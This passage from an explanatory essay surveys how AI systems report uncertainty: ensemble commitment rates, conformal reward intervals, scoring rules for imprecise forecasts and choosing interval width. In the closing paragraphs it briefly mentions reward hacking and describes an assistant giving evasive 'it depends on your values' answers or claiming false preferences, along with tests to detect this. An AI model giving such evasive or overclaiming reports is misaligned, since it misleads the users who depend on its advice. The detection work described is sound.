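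On multiple-choice science questions, three versions of the system, built on different language models, committed to a single answer 73–91% of the time and were right in 89–98% of those cases. The lists averaged 1.1 to 1.5 options, counting a single answer as a list of one. On open questions about a passage, replacing the passage with a wrong one lowered the commitment rate from 31–48% to 4–8%.

The bounds improved accuracy only slightly. When the version built on Gemma answered the 80% of these open questions on which it was most certain, it was right 85.0% of the time using the bounds and 84.5% using the average of the same adapters. The bounds helped more with reporting uncertainty, because the interval rule doesn't need the confidence threshold that a developer using the average has to choose. Developers who know how harmful errors are can use the lower probability directly. If a wrong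 answer loses κ times what a right one gains, the model should answer only when the lower probability is at least κ/(1 + κ), which is 50% for κ = 1 and 90% for κ = 9.

All of these tests used factual questions. The only test that touched on values compared 250 harmful requests with 250 ordinary ones. The Gemma version committed on 97% of the harmful requests and 38% of the ordinary ones, because safety training had made all its adapters refuse in the same way. Manchingal and colleagues conclude that commitment measures how much a model's adapters agree with each other and can't be used to detect harm. For the same reason, five adapters that had learned one group's moral views would commit to those views, however much the public disagreed.

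### Reward intervals with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to adjust a model's ranges until they contain the true value at a stated rate. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply it to reward models. With an allowed error rate of 10%, their method works as follows:

1. The reward model predicts quantiles of an answer's rating, which divide the possible ratings into slices of equal probability.
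2. For each held-out answer, the method counts how many neighboring slices it needs to include the actual rating, always using the shortest block of that many slices.
3. It sorts the counts. With 999 held-out answers, it takes the 900th smallest.
4. A new answer's interval is its shortest block with that number of slices.

If the new answer comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its count is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 900, in which case the interval contains the rating. This probability is an average over answers, so intervals could fail more often for some kinds of answer. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for individual answers, but only for very large samples and a model whose quantiles become accurate. Reinforcement learning changes the source of the answers, which they acknowledge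 may make the intervals less reliable.

The interval covers the rating that an annotator would give. If annotators overrate long answers, a well-calibrated interval contains the inflated rating.

During training, the method treats the interval's width as a measure of noise and multiplies an answer's influence by S/(S + N), where S is the estimated variance in true quality within a group of answers and N is the noise variance. If S is 4 and N is 36, the answer keeps a tenth of its influence. Pan and colleagues calculate the noise's standard deviation by dividing the full width by 1.645, but a normal distribution's 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so their N is four times too large. The method also gives little weight to answers that divide people, because it doesn't distinguish disagreement from error.

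Pan and colleagues tested the method on value judgments, using human-preference datasets with ratings of helpfulness, overall quality and severity of harm. For the half of the answers with the narrowest intervals, the model explained 54%, 79% and 99% of the variance in these ratings, compared with 53%, 77% and 96% for the best competing methods. Pan and colleagues write that the method reduces reward hacking, but they report no reinforcement learning results. They also don't report how wide the intervals were or how often they contained the rating.

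Other conformal methods select a language model's outputs. Manchingal and colleagues describe one from 2024 that calibrates sampling and rejection so that the returned set contains an acceptable answer at a stated rate, and others that make answers less specific to keep them factual. Such a guarantee requires somebody to decide which answers are acceptable. That is often easy for a factual question, but for career advice the guarantee would depend on the judgment of whoever labeled the calibration examples.

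### Checking a reported range

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that, for example, 70% of the events they give a 70% probability happen. Intervals have the right coverage if they contain the true value as often as claimed. Both checks require something observable. The prediction "You'll pick A with a probability of 62%" can be tested by observing enough picks, but nobody can observe whether A is worth between 10 and 100 points.

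Good coverage isn't enough, because an interval that includes every possible value has perfect coverage. For exact probabilities, strictly proper scoring rules solve this problem, because people get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. The Brier score gives a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, where q is the reported probability. Someone who believes the probability is 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21 if they report 70%, and 0.25 if they report either 50% or 90%.

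In 2012, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that no real-valued, strictly proper score of this kind exists for imprecise forecasts. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a related result, which is easy to see for intervals. Suppose that honesty must be at least as good as any other report under every probability in the forecaster's set:

- Someone who believes "60% to 80%" must expect to do at least as well by reporting that as by reporting "0% to 100%", for every probability from 60% to 80%.
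- Someone who believes "0% to 100%" must expect to do at least as well by reporting that as by reporting "60% to 80%", for every probability, including those from 60% to 80%.

The reports "60% to 80%" and "0% to 100%" must therefore have the same expected score when the probability is 60% and when it is 80%. A report's expected score is a linear function of the probability, and two linear functions that agree at two points are identical. So the two reports always earn the same score, as does every other interval, which means a scoring rule that never penalizes honest imprecision can't reward an informative range.

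In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler slightly generalize the 2012 theorem. They use it to argue that two views held by the philosopher Jim Joyce can't both be right: that accuracy makes beliefs rational, and that beliefs can be sets of probabilities.

Singh and colleagues get around the theorem by involving the person who will use the forecast. If the forecaster knows that the user will act on the midpoint, "60% to 80%" and "50% to 90%" lead to the same action and the same pay. Instead, the user receives the report, draws a weight at random, acts on the corresponding point in the range, and pays the forecaster a share of the result. With a weight of one quarter on the upper end, "60% to 80%" becomes 65%. Because any weight might be drawn, a forecaster who applies the drawn weight to their own beliefs does best by reporting both ends truthfully. The method requires each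 probability to have a different best action. The forecaster must also let the user's random draw settle questions on which the forecaster is undecided, which is harder to accept for a conflict between career and family than for the chance of rain.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) offer a different reply in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*. They keep an ordinary score for exact forecasts and ask which forecasts a person with a set of probabilities would permit. Suppose somebody thinks the probability is either 60% or 80% and nothing in between. The decision rule E-admissibility permits only those two forecasts, while maximality permits everything from 60% to 80%. Maximin with the Brier score permits only 60%, the value nearest to 50%, so an assistant that used maximin would appear to have an exact belief. The method recovers the full set only if the forecaster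 lists every permitted forecast, and the score doesn't penalize leaving some out.

### Too wide to use, too narrow to trust

The right width depends partly on the user. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, give a list of n answers a value of

(θ + (1 − θ)/n) / n

if it contains the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. The number θ, between 1 and 3, measures how much the user likes caution. A single right answer is always worth 1. A pair that contains the right answer is worth 0.5 when θ is 1, 0.75 when θ is 2, and 1 when θ is 3. If the two likeliest answers have probabilities of 60% and 30%, a single answer has an expected value of 0.6. The pair is worth 0.45 to a user with θ = 1 and about 0.68 to a user with θ = 2, who should therefore get the pair.

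To find θ, Lopes de Souza and colleagues ask the user to choose between two classifiers based on their records. One might give a single right answer in 80% of cases, while the other does so in 65% and gives a pair containing the right answer in another 20%. These records are equally good when θ is 2, so the user's choice places θ above or below 2, which halves its possible range. Four such choices narrow the range to an eighth of a point. The procedure worked on standard tables of data and images, but the researchers didn't test it on values. To use it on a list of jobs, the user would have to judge afterward which job had been right for them.

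The number of ensemble members also affects the width of the intervals. Adding adapters to Manchingal and colleagues' system can widen its intervals but never narrow them, so a developer could make the system look more decisive by removing adapters. With five adapters, the intervals contained the observed accuracy in 24 of 30 groups of multiple-choice questions, and most of the failures were in groups where the model was most confident.

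People who report uncertainty can also have an incentive to be vague. Schervish and colleagues describe a bookmaker who has to offer prices to a gambler who already knows the result. Any informative price lets the gambler win. The bookmaker's safe strategy is to offer to buy the bet for nothing and sell it for the full prize, which amounts to reporting only that the probability is between 0 and 1. A company whose assistant gives advice has a similar incentive if critics judge that advice only after seeing the outcome, because "it depends on what you value" can never turn out wrong.

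Developers can test for this with pairs of options when they already know whether the person's values rank them. In the job example, C is better than D for both career and family, so an assistant is being evasive if it tells the person that the choice between C and D depends on their values. Developers can test for the opposite error with A and B. This person's values don't rank either one above the other, so an assistant that reports a clear winner is claiming to know a preference the person doesn't have.
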